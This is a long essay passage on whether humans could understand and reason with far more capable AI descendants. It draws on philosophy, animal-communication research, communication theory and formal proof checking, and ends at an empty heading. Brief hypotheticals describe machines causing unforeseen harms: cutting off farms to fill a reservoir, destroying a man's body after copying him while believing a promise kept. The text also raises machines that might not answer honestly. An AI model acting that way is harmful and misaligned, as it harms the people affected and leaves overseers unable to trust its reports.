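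If the agents do have beliefs, the remaining obstacle to interpreting them is how quickly those beliefs change. Suppose an interpreter needs to hear a thousand sentences before her translation starts to work. She will never be able to translate an agent that rewrites its language after every ten sentences, but if it does so once a year, her translation may work for eleven months. She can understand the agent today without being able to predict what it will believe next year, just as a biographer can understand her subject without predicting the effects of his future stroke. Roden's argument shows at most that an agent which changes itself drastically and often would be uninterpretable, and such an agent might have trouble cooperating with its own later selves.

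By 2018 Roden was describing hyperplasticity as an ideal limit that may not be possible in a world like ours. He wrote that he had introduced it to be "salutary not demonstrative", as a warning that human ideas of agency may not apply to beings very unlike us. He also raised a difficulty like Davidson's. If nobody could see, interpret or recognise such a thing as an agent, it is unclear what calling it one would mean.

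Roden defines an agent minimally, as a system that maintains itself and exploits its surroundings to survive. People could recognise such an agent without interpreting it, by watching it gather fuel and repair damage. But Roden thinks a true hyperplastic would have nothing fixed to maintain except its ability to change. Even a hurricane keeps its shape for a few days while it draws energy from the sea. Observers who saw less order than that would have little reason to suspect a mind, even if one were there.

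### Whether anything is permanently uninterpretable

Roden's claim that hyperplastic agents would be "radically uninterpretable" is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, which argued that the set of things humans could never interpret "is not defined". An absolute inability to understand some being would have to be part of the human essence, and he denies that humans have one. People already think with the help of notebooks and computers, and future technology might connect them to minds they can't follow at present. In an outline of that essay, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, he had made the slightly different claim that Davidson's argument shows at most that posthumans would be interpretable in principle, though not necessarily by us.

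The two positions are compatible if the later one rules out only one method of interpretation. If Roden's argument works, hyperplastic agents can't understand each other in terms of belief and desire any more than humans can understand them that way. The obstacle would lie in the agents themselves, so it doesn't depend on a human essence. Roden also says that we couldn't understand such agents without abandoning our present framework, and that they would need "an entirely different idiom" to understand themselves. Humans might one day learn that idiom. But if "radically uninterpretable" means that humans could never understand hyperplastic agents by any method, then these agents form the kind of class that the earlier essay says does not exist.

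The earlier argument also has a weakness, because creatures can have limits without having essences. Dogs evolved gradually from other animals and may have no essential properties, yet they cannot learn calculus. Roden accepts that people might be unable to understand posthuman thought unless they had been altered in similar ways. His optimism depends on those alterations being available. Nagel would say that someone who needed such a large improvement was no longer one of "us" in his sense, so the two philosophers disagree more about who counts as "us" than about what unaltered humans could understand.

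### Meaning without a human-like mind

Roden and Davidson both treat interpretation as finding out what someone believes and wants. Cappelen and Dever propose a way to say what a machine's states are about without first deciding whether it has a human-like psychology, and they leave aside whether it is conscious. In their example, a bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application after a neural network gives her a score of 550, and she wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank could show her about 150,000 weighted connections between the network's units, but none of them is labelled as being about credit.

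They look for the answer partly outside the network because they are externalists, who hold that what a word or state means depends on its connections with the world, as the meaning of "water" depends on its connection with H₂O. They argue that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings, and they try to remove the specifically human features. The network's designers trained it on millions of old cases and compared its scores with human assessors' scores. With different training data, the same network might have learned to identify people's favourite films. Its history therefore helps to explain why 550 is about credit, although the network may have no beliefs about Lucie.

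Davidson favours the interpretation that makes the speaker agree with us as far as possible. Cappelen and Dever suggest judging interpretations by how much the interpreter learns from them. Their standard suits machines better, because a system may be informative about the world where it disagrees with people. It could also help with Roden's strange minds, since an observer might establish that a pattern in the bridge builders' workspace tracks the tension in a cable without settling whether the builders believe anything.

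But knowing what a state is about can leave a lot unexplained. Lucie may accept that 550 concerns her creditworthiness and still have no idea why she got it. The network's training history may also support more than one account of what the state is about. If the old assessors regularly marked down applicants from one part of town who went on to repay their loans, the network may have learned to track creditworthiness badly or the assessors' opinions well. We can't tell which from the training data alone, just as we can't tell from a single remark about a yawl whether the friend has made a mistake or uses the word differently.

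Lucie's bank at least knows who chose the data and why. When machines choose the training data for other machines, people may have no record of the choice or the reasons for it, and an agent that has rewritten itself many times may retain little of what its training produced. Its interpreters would have to start, like Davidson's, from what it does and in what circumstances.

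## What failures to understand other animals show

Biologists try to work out what animal calls mean from the animals' behaviour and circumstances, but after decades of effort they can translate very little. Some people take this as a warning that the gap between us and our mind children may be like the gap between other animals and us.

That comparison has two directions, which people often confuse. We are more capable than whales, so our failure to understand them corresponds to our descendants failing to understand us. Our failure to understand our descendants corresponds to a dog's failure to understand why its owner is signing a mortgage. The whales therefore can't show that a much more capable mind would be beyond us. As far as anyone knows, whales are hard to understand because they live very differently from people and we have few ways to check a guess about what they mean, not because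 they are too clever.

Whales might still show how poorly people understand any creature whose life is unlike their own, regardless of which is more intelligent. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the example of a lion or a bat.

### Wittgenstein's lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the late 1940s, "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it." Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, quotes a critic who replies that lions communicate perfectly well, and that Wittgenstein might have agreed if he had gone and watched some.

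Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, discusses two more careful readings. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought that a lion's life is too different from ours for any noise it made to count as speech, so a talking lion in a story is really a human being in a lion's shape. Hans-Johann Glock thought that lions might have a language but that we could never learn it. Schroeder rejects the first reading because someone who believed that talking lions were impossible would hardly make that point by describing what would happen if one talked. Schroeder also rejects Glock's reading, because it conflicts with Wittgenstein's own view, close to Davidson's, that we wouldn't call noises a language if we could never learn to understand them.

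Schroeder interprets Wittgenstein's remark about the lion through the remarks around it. Shortly before it, Wittgenstein describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a strange country and still can't understand the people. In another manuscript he adds that someone could express everything inside him and we still might not understand him, for instance if he got angry when we saw no reason for it. On this reading, Wittgenstein is attacking the idea that understanding someone means seeing what is going on in their mind. A male lion that takes over a pride, for example, may kill the male cubs his predecessor fathered, and we would find this just as strange if he announced it beforehand in clear English.

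Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, similarly distinguishes understanding a person from understanding their words. He suggests that understanding a language requires understanding a form of life, meaning the shared practices in which its words have a use, while understanding a person requires understanding a whole life.

Being able to predict what someone will do isn't enough to understand them either. Schroeder describes a Monty Python sketch in which a salesman puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress". We can easily predict his behavior, but we can't make sense of it. In Schroeder's strongest sense, understanding someone means being able to imagine doing the same yourself, which requires some agreement in taste and morals.

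This reading fits the text best, and it applies directly to mind children. Suppose a machine calmly deletes a copy of itself and explains in perfect English that the copy was using too much electricity. Its makers would understand every word and could predict the next deletion, without being able to imagine doing such a thing themselves. But Wittgenstein also used Englishwomen, as other Europeans saw them, as an example of people someone might never understand. The difficulty he had in mind occurs within one species and comes in degrees, so it doesn't support the idea of an untranslatable language.

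### Nagel's bat

A different difficulty concerns experience. Most bats find their way by shrieking and detecting the echoes. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) assumes that bats have experiences, meaning that there is something it is like for a bat to be a bat. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects by mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel says this shows only what it would be like for that person to behave like a bat.

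Thomas Nagel argues that studying a bat's brain wouldn't tell us what it is like to be a bat, because scientists with quite different senses could all learn the same facts about a brain, whereas an experience belongs to a particular point of view. He concludes that some facts can't be expressed in any human language. But he allows for partial understanding. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar.

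Wittgenstein's lion is hard to understand because we don't share its way of living, and Nagel's bat because we don't share its experience. Either kind of failure can happen without the other. A zoologist may see why a bat turned left and have no idea what the echo was like for the bat. A traveller abroad may know what anger feels like but not see what his hosts are angry about. If a mind child had no experiences, Nagel's problem wouldn't arise, but its makers might still be unable to understand it because they didn't share its way of living.

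### The honeybee's dance

Neither philosopher was reporting on the science of animal communication. Its clearest success is the decoding of the honeybee's waggle dance by the Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch. A bee that has found food returns to the hive, runs in a straight line across the comb while waggling its body, circles back and repeats the run. The angle between the run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and a longer run means the food is further away. If the food lies 40 degrees to the right of the sun, the bee runs 40 degrees to the right of straight up.

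Critics suspected that the other bees ignored the dance and followed the smell of the food. In the 1970s the biologist James Gould tested this by painting over the small, simple eyes on top of the dancers' heads and shining a lamp into the hive. The dancers could hardly detect the lamp and used gravity as usual. The bees watching them took the lamp for the sun, misread the angle, and flew in the misread direction, where the dancers had never been.

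ScienceAlert reports that researchers have since built a robot bee that can recruit other bees with its dance and lead them to a chosen spot. The dance probably also carries touch and sound signals about food quality, which nobody has fully decoded. It deals with only one subject, and von Frisch and Gould succeeded because that subject is something people can measure and move. Communication between animals about their friendships would be much harder to check.

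### Apes that learned human signs

Other researchers tried to teach human signals to animals. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught signs from American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Washoe, and reported that she combined them. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned about 125 signs and seemed to be making sentences. When Terrace and his colleagues studied the videotapes, they found that Nim mostly signed after a teacher had prompted him, and often repeated the teacher's own signs. In his longest utterance, of 16 signs, he asked for an orange over and over. They concluded in 1979 that he had no grammar.

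Defenders of the research blamed Nim's repetitive lessons and frequent changes of teacher. Kanzi, a bonobo that Sue Savage-Rumbaugh studied, was a stronger case. He picked up his first symbols by watching his mother's lessons, and in tests published in 1993 he correctly carried out 72% of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. Sceptics replied that he could often succeed by recognising a few words and doing the obvious thing with the objects in front of him. Apes can clearly learn many signs and follow some new requests. Researchers still dispute whether any ape learned grammar, and we learn little from the experiments about what apes communicate to each other.

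### What researchers know about sperm whale codas

Sperm whales exchange codas, bursts of clicks that generally last less than two seconds. Biologists had sorted the codas of one Caribbean clan into 21 types. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 codas from at least 60 whales and found that the whales combine 18 rhythms with five tempos. The whales also sometimes add an extra click, and they gradually stretch or shrink their codas during an exchange. At least 143 combinations of these features occur frequently.

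The whales appear to notice these details. Overlapping codas from two whales differed in length by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for codas of the same type that didn't overlap. The other whale was also more likely to join in, pause or stop after a coda with an extra click.

A choice among 21 equally likely codas carries log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. If whales could freely combine all 18 rhythms and 5 tempos, with or without the extra click, and with rising, falling or constant length, they would have 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540 codas, and each could carry at most about 9.1 bits. A combination lock with 540 settings has the same capacity, though its settings don't mean anything. Sharma and colleagues studied the structure of codas, not their meaning, and didn't play codas back to whales to see how they responded.

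Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, analysed 1,214 codas and found two spectral patterns, rather like two vowels. One has a single strong resonance below 10 kilohertz and the other has two. The patterns rarely mix within a coda, which suggests that the whales control them. Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, added five parallels with human sound systems, including a contrast between short and long versions of one "vowel".

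Beguš told Scientific American that researchers don't know for certain whether the vowels carry meaning. They have established that clans use different codas, so a coda can identify a whale's clan, much as an accent can identify a speaker's home town.

Project CETI, the nonprofit organisation behind much of this research, has also studied how sperm whales respond to ships. *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, 2026) reports that whales shortened the gaps between clicks and used one pattern more than another when vessels were nearby. They may be communicating about the ship or only making themselves heard over its noise.

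Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Rhythm of the Deep*, found that the last two sperm whale codas predict the next one better than the last coda alone. But a program could predict every coda perfectly without showing whether the whales were communicating about squid or greeting each other. In *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (October 2026), finding out what codas encode is still described as a goal.

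### The Doctor Dolittle challenge

DolphinGemma, which Google announced in April 2025, has the same limitation. It is a language model trained on the sounds of Atlantic spotted dolphins to predict which sound is likely to come next. The Wild Dolphin Project, which supplied the recordings, also uses invented whistles to stand for objects that dolphins like, such as scarves and seagrass, and hopes that the dolphins will copy a whistle to ask for one. If that works, people and dolphins will share a few invented words, but nobody will have translated the dolphins' own sounds.

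The neurobiologists Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi proposed a standard for attempts to communicate with animals, which they named after Doctor Dolittle. A machine meets this standard if it uses the animal's own signals in a variety of situations and gets the response that another animal of the species would get. The robot bee fails because it can communicate only about places, and Kanzi's keyboard symbols fail because people invented them.

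Yovel and Rechavi (2023), in *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge*, identify three obstacles to using AI to communicate with animals. First, a machine can generate new calls, but it is very hard to establish in what context an animal would use them, and people's own view of the world biases their guesses. Second, software finds misleading patterns. If most recordings of an alarm call came from rainy mornings, a program might learn to detect rain. Only controlled experiments on the animals' responses can expose such mistakes. Third, animals seem to communicate about only a few matters, such as danger and courtship, so they may have no calls for anything else we want to ask about. More computing power would help least with this third obstacle.

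The Coller Dolittle prize awards $100,000 a year for progress and reserves $10 million in equity or $500,000 in cash for a breakthrough. The 2025 prize went to researchers who found evidence that dolphins share whistles with context-specific meanings, which the Jeremy Coller Foundation calls a "possible language-like communication system". Julie Elie won in 2026 for work on zebra finches. She sorted their calls by apparent meaning, then tested whether the birds grouped them the same way. According to Scientific American, they sometimes confused calls with related meanings, such as aggression and distress, but not calls that merely sounded alike. This is better evidence about meaning than any pattern in recordings, because the birds' responses could have contradicted her categories. It establishes only broad categories, though, not what a finch conveys on a particular occasion.

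### Descendants could read what we wrote

These obstacles would matter little to a descendant that wanted to understand people. Unlike whales, humans have left dictionaries, letters, films, recipes and court records, often with explanations of what they meant, and language models have already learned from a great deal of this material. A descendant could use it to build a detailed model of how people think, predict what someone will say, and correct the model when its predictions are wrong. While people are still around, it could also ask them. Our difficulty understanding whales is therefore poor evidence that our descendants would be unable to understand us.

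Records have limits too. Nagel imagines Martians who study humans and can identify only a few general types of mental state. They would be wrong to conclude that human experience has no more specific character. A descendant that had never felt pain could read everything ever written about toothache and still be in a similar position. It might also predict that parents will run into a burning house for a child without being able to imagine doing so itself, and so understand people in one of Schroeder's senses but not in another.

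### We can ask for an explanation

People trying to understand a machine have an advantage over dogs trying to understand people, because they can say which part of an explanation they didn't follow. They can ask for an example, a simpler case or the reason for a particular step, and then ask about the answer. The closest an animal has come to this may be Alex, a grey parrot who, according to his trainer Irene Pepperberg, looked in a mirror and asked what colour he was. That question needed only a one-word answer. Asking questions helps people only if the machine is willing to answer and answers honestly.

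Sandis, in *Wittgenstein and why AI cannot talk to animals*, argues that sharing a concept means sharing a form of life and its everyday practices. If so, a machine's explanations might depend on practices that people don't take part in. Baron (2026), in *If an alien could talk*, is more hopeful. In Andy Weir's novel *Project Hail Mary*, which he discusses, a human and an alien have to solve the same engineering problems to survive. One sees by light and the other by sound, but physics is the same for both, and each can check whether the other's plan works. They start by talking about materials and airlocks and eventually discuss sadness and sarcasm. Baron admits that the later translations would be imperfect, as "happiness" is for the French *bonheur*, but thinks they could keep a conversation going.

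Ellis (2024), in *If an alien could talk, could we understand it?*, agrees that logic doesn't close an alien's language to us, but thinks that our lives might have too little in common for us to understand each other without a great deal of luck. Mind children should be easier than aliens at first, because they start with human languages and work on human problems. Ellis's worry becomes more serious for descendants many generations later, who might share neither. (What two minds need if they have no common language at all is partly a mathematical question.)

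### Whether the difference is one of degree

People also have a general language, in which they can define new terms and build on them without any obvious limit. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that this kind of ability makes humans universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. A more advanced mind might have more speed and memory, but that would be a difference of degree, which people could partly make up with computers.

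One way to test the claim is to imagine a dog and a person who each have a thousand healthy years and a patient tutor. The dog would presumably still not understand a mortgage, while the person could master dozens of sciences. Pierucci and colleagues point out that a machine may produce ideas that people can understand but were unlikely to think of themselves. Deutsch's view implies that, given enough time, people could understand anything a machine could explain.

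Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about three billion words in 70 years. If the shortest adequate explanation of a discovery took four billion, they would die before finishing it, even if no sentence in it was difficult. A better teacher might find a shorter explanation, since one new concept can replace many pages, but some discoveries may not have a short one.

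People could fall behind a machine's discoveries even if they could understand each one. Suppose a machine makes one important discovery a month, and each takes a person a year to learn. Twelve people could keep up by sharing the work, although none of them would understand more than a twelfth of the discoveries. If each discovery depended on all the earlier ones, sharing wouldn't help, and after ten years nobody would have learned more than ten of the 120 discoveries.

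Memory also limits understanding, as it did for the reader of the ten-million-line proof. Deutsch is probably right that humans differ from dogs in kind, since people can keep acquiring new concepts. But an explanation could still be too long for a person to follow in a lifetime, or too complex to hold in memory.

### What remains of the comparison

The comparison with other animals is weakest for language, because people taught the machines to speak, can question them, and have left them an enormous record of human life. Nothing in the study of whales or bees suggests that people and machines would have to guess what the other means. The comparison is stronger for experience, where Nagel's problem could affect both sides, and for motives that one side can describe but the other can't imagine having.

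It also holds for some decisions. A dog at the vet's can't tell an injection that will save its life from one that will end it, and has to rely on its owner. A person might be no better able to judge a machine's plan as a whole if the explanation would take ten years and the decision was due on Friday. But unlike the dog, the person could ask what the plan involved, check part of the answer with somebody else, and let the deadline pass without agreeing.

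## What unlike minds need in order to reason with each other

People who can't judge a machine's whole plan may still be able to deal with it in other ways. Suppose a machine runs a town's reservoir. The councillors can expect the taps to keep running without knowing how the machine will set the valves. They can trade with it, offering electricity in return for a promise of water in August. If it reports that the water is safe, a laboratory can test a sample. They would have more trouble understanding why the machine drained the east basin in March. The machine may have even more trouble persuading them to let their gardens die for the sake of the fish.

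These dealings can be roughly ordered by how much common ground they generally need, from least to most: predicting what another mind will do, exchanging goods or promises with it, checking its claims, understanding them, and coming to share one of its values. People can sometimes manage a later one without an earlier one. For example, the laboratory can test the water even if nobody can predict what the valves will do.

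### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a character with greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out everything such a character would do, a writer would have to be as clever as the character.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on this problem, uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as its main example. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't do that, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would succeed. As a player gets stronger, observers become more confident that it will win, even though they are less sure what its next move will be.

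The essay compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, using the probabilities an observer would give to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer has the same expectations about either player's next move, but very different expectations about who will win. Suppose the observer can always narrow the choice to one sound move and one losing move, but can't tell which is which. Deep Blue always finds the sound move, but RandomBlue has only an even chance on each turn, so its chance of surviving 40 turns is (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. A surprising move is therefore probably better than it looks if Deep Blue made it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

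This kind of prediction requires some knowledge of what the other mind is trying to do and evidence that it is good at it. The knowledge can be incomplete. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

But confidence that a machine will reach its goal doesn't extend to its side effects. The councillors may rightly expect a full reservoir and still be surprised when the machine fills it by cutting off the farms upstream. Makers face the same problem when they approve a successor. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that they must do so without knowing exactly what it will sense or do. If they are wrong about its goal, its competence makes their mistake more serious.

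### Trade, promises and scarcity

People can trade with very little common ground. Herodotus describes Carthaginian merchants who laid out goods on an African beach, returned to their ships and sent up smoke. The local people came down, left gold beside the goods and withdrew. If the merchants thought the gold was enough, they took it and left. Otherwise they waited on board until the people added more. Each side had to want what the other had, recognise an offer and refrain from taking both piles.

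Promises need more, because they concern things that can't be shown yet, such as next August's water. Both sides have to agree on what would count as breaking the promise, and each needs a reason to expect the other to keep it. Repeated dealings can supply that reason, at least while each side still needs the other. But the two sides can disagree about what counts as breaking a promise without noticing. For example, the machine that copied the sleeping baker and destroyed his body might have promised to keep him alive and believed that it had.

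Minsky (1985) argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that any intelligence would develop many of the ideas that trade requires. Every mind has limited time, space and materials, so it needs ways to represent things, causes and goals, and to decide how much to use for each goal. Minsky also argued that aliens who saw each scene as a seamless whole couldn't learn from experience. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a mind that didn't group some features into objects would never see the same thing twice.

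He also thought that some ideas are so much simpler than the alternatives that almost any search will find them first. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the simplest possible computer programs in order and ran them. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or looped. The few that did anything interesting all counted in the same way, by adding one symbol at a time to a string.

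Arithmetic is also hard to change in small ways. Suppose someone tries to leave out the number 4 and says that 2 + 2 = 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once everything is consistent again, only the names of the numbers have changed. If someone instead decides that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal 0 and 4 + 5 must equal 3, which makes the system useless for counting things such as sheep. Minsky concluded that aliens who had anything like arithmetic would have ours.

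Minsky called his arguments "very weak", and they are much stronger for numbers than for goals. Listing programs from the simplest upwards is only one way to search, and a very large network that learns from examples might not reach ideas in the same order. Minsky accepted that minds which had evolved far beyond survival and control of the physical world might have concerns we couldn't understand. He hoped they would still keep accounts of space and time, which could serve as a "universal currency".

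The first mind children share ideas with us whether or not this argument is right, because they learn from human writing. The argument matters more for distant descendants that have lost most of what they inherited.

### Getting help from a stranger

The computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan proved that someone can get help from a helper whose language they don't know, provided they can check the help. In their example, Alice is an extraterrestrial and Bob is a human with a hard yes-or-no question. Bob doesn't know how to talk to Alice, but their paper *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007) defines her as helpful if some efficient way of talking to her gets the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, whatever messages she has already exchanged.

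The condition about earlier messages rules out an Alice who tosses a secret coin before each reply and reverses her answer if it lands heads. Bob could never learn to use her answers, although someone who knew how the coin landed each time could use them.

Bob lists every possible way of conversing, starting with the shortest, and tries them in turn. With each one, he asks for an answer and an interactive proof, in which he poses a series of partly random follow-up questions that would very likely expose a false answer. If the answer fails this test, he moves on to the next way of conversing.

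This works for problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, a class that computer scientists call PSPACE. It includes many questions about board games, such as which player can force a win from a given position. Juba and Sudan also proved that if Alice may use any efficient recoding of her language, no Bob can rely on every helpful Alice for problems outside PSPACE. For each Bob, there is an Alice who could help somebody else but misleads him.

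The theorem guarantees that Bob gets correct answers, but not that he and Alice mean the same things by their words. If Alice used "left" to mean right and "clockwise" to mean anticlockwise, their conversation might make sense to both of them and they might never discover the difference. Juba and Sudan count this as a success because Bob gets what he wanted.

It can also be extremely slow. Suppose Alice ignores every message that doesn't begin with a password of *k* binary digits. Bob may have to try all 2*ᵏ* possibilities. A 40-digit password allows about 1.1 trillion, which would take almost 35,000 years at one try a second. Forty binary digits encode only five characters of ordinary computer text, and the rules of an unknown language would be much longer. Juba and Sudan proved that no method avoids this exponential growth in time in general, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation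 is false.

Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, offer a way round the problem that depends on why Alice has a password. If she wants to keep strangers out, Bob can hardly complain about the delay. But she may have chosen it because it seemed an obvious way to begin, just as some printers expect every file to open with the same few characters. They describe Alice's expectations about how people will talk to her as a probability distribution *Q*, and Bob's guess about those expectations as another distribution, *P*. The agreement between them is

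α(*P*, *Q*) = Σᵤ min{*P*(*u*), *Q*(*u*)}

where *u* runs over the possible ways of talking. If Bob gives three greetings probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Alice gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the agreement is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. The time Bob needs is at most a fixed power of *T*/α, where *T* is the time Alice takes with the users she expects.

Even slight agreement therefore helps a great deal. With α at 0.01, *T*/α is a hundred times larger than with perfect agreement, but that is still far better than a trillion blind guesses. People and today's language models start with a lot of agreement. Language drift would reduce it, but two communities that kept some record of how they used to talk might never have to start with none.

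*Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) extends the approach to other goals. Juba and Sudan argue that, in general, parties can communicate without a common language if their goals are compatible and each can check whether its own goal has been met.

### Checking a proof before understanding it

Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how someone found the factors. Machines now produce far more impressive results that people can check in much the same way.

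The earlier example of a proof with ten million short lines is no longer hypothetical. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely on its own. Reading it at one line a second would take 150 days without a break. Nobody has to read it to check it, because Claude wrote it in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. A small program at the core of Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, regardless of who wrote it or whether any human finds it enlightening.

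Unlike Fermat's theorem, which already had a proof that mathematicians understood, the results Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 were new. They concern lattice cryptography, which protects messages using hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* that an internal research version of Claude discovered the results. AI models also wrote the formal proofs, and Lean checked 132 main theorems.

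The most important one concerns a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, gives its running time as *n*^O(log *n*) for a fixed number of components, where *n* is the size of each component. This grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the O notation leaves out factors that don't depend on *n*, and these can be enormous. The current US standards use *n* = 256. If every omitted factor were 1, the formula would give 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps. The group called the real number of quantum operations "galactic" and estimated that it is far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

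People could be confident that the theorem was true before they knew what it meant for the systems they use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, expected that working out those implications would take weeks or months. The cryptographers had already used AI models to improve the attack and estimate the computing resources it would need.

People may safely skip the 13 million lines, but they still have to read the theorem and understand what it says. Suppose a machine proves that a cipher is secure, but its definition of "secure" covers only attackers who try fewer than a hundred keys. Lean would accept the proof, even though the cipher might be worthless. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that such proofs depend heavily on the wording of the theorem, which human experts often need to check. Google DeepMind's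 *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a similar warning.

They also need to trust the checking program. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that Lean has had a bug that affected its reliability, and recommends tests to run before relying on code that an AI wrote. It also gives evidence that checking is worthwhile. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had been checked in Lean.

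Some claims are easier to check than any theorem. When Claude found an attack that broke a weakened version of the HAWK signature scheme in a few hours, anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the keys. In every case the weaker party needs a test of success that it can apply itself before it has to act. The town's laboratory can test the reservoir only for known poisons.

### Translating without a dictionary

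Understanding what another mind claims usually requires some form of translation. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when translation is possible if no sentence is available in both languages. They define the correct translation as the one an imaginary mermaid, fluent in both English and whale, would give.

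The method relies on knowing which translations are plausible. A language model gives "The calf nursed from its mother" more than a thousand times the probability of "The calf nursed from its father." A program can therefore try many possible translators and keep the one whose output is most plausible overall.

In one illustration, the English sentences state that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat tiny crustaceans. The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". In the English sentences, only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" must mean shark. The shark also eats "eog", which must be salmon, and the salmon eats "bennog", which must be herring. Of the 24 ways to match the three Welsh animal names with different English ones, only this one turns every Welsh sentence into one of the English sentences.

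Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to random networks of facts. They prove that, with at least 99% probability, the translator's error rate is at most of the order of

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *n* is the number of things the target language describes, *r* is the number the source language describes, *d* is the average number of facts about each thing, and *m* is the number of source sentences. α measures how far the two languages agree about the facts, from just above 0 to 1. More sentences reduce the second term but not the first. If agreement falls by half, keeping the first term the same takes four times as many facts about each thing, so languages with more facts about each thing need less agreement.

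A second model assumes no grammar in the source language. It relies on both languages leaving out the same kinds of nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Here too, translation becomes more accurate as the source language grows richer relative to the translator's complexity.

Both proofs assume that the mermaid's translator is among the candidates, and that different source sentences always have different translations. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the two models only on artificial languages, and don't present either as an accurate picture of natural language. Nobody knows the relevant figures for whales. Their codas may be too simple for the method to work, but a mind child's language would probably be rich enough.

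Relying on plausibility is a more serious problem with strange minds. If a descendant sincerely believed something that people find absurd, the method might select a translation that made it sound sensible. Davidson's principle of charity carries a similar risk. Some of what the descendant said might also have no English equivalent, so the mermaid might only be able to offer a placeholder, such as "(something about echolocation)", which would be correct but not very informative.

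### When two models must share a variable

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one mind can be sure that another has the information needed to express one of the first mind's concepts. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities the agents infer rather than observe directly.

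Suppose Ruth and Tarn, the engineer and the descendant from the floodgate, are studying a sealed tank of gas. *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated pockets of the gas, and Ruth explains what they have in common by their temperature, Λ. Her variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Ruth knows Λ, learning more about *X*₁ tells her nothing more about *X*₂.
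- Redundancy: she can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

Temperature very nearly meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Tarn's variable also meets the mediation condition, Tarn can calculate the temperature from it. This is because the variable must include any information the two pockets share, and either pocket is enough to determine the temperature.

They also prove the converse. Ruth doesn't know what variable Tarn uses. It might be the complete state of one pocket, which would also meet the mediation condition. So if she wants a guarantee that holds whatever variable Tarn uses, hers has to be one that anybody could work out from either pocket alone.

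The guarantee still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another thousand times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, and leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority Carol noted.

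The guarantee is only that Tarn can recover Ruth's temperature. Tarn's variable may also include a great deal that Ruth cannot recover. The agents also have to agree on how to divide the world into parts and on what they expect to observe in each part. Even then, they have to discover which of their words refer to the shared variable, and some parts of the world may have no natural latent to share.

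A natural latent can also disappear. The baker's pulse and his conversation normally indicate the same thing about whether he is alive, but after the machine copies him they no longer do. No single variable can then match both, so Ruth has no guarantee that her idea of being alive corresponds to anything in Tarn's model.

### Machines that translate machines

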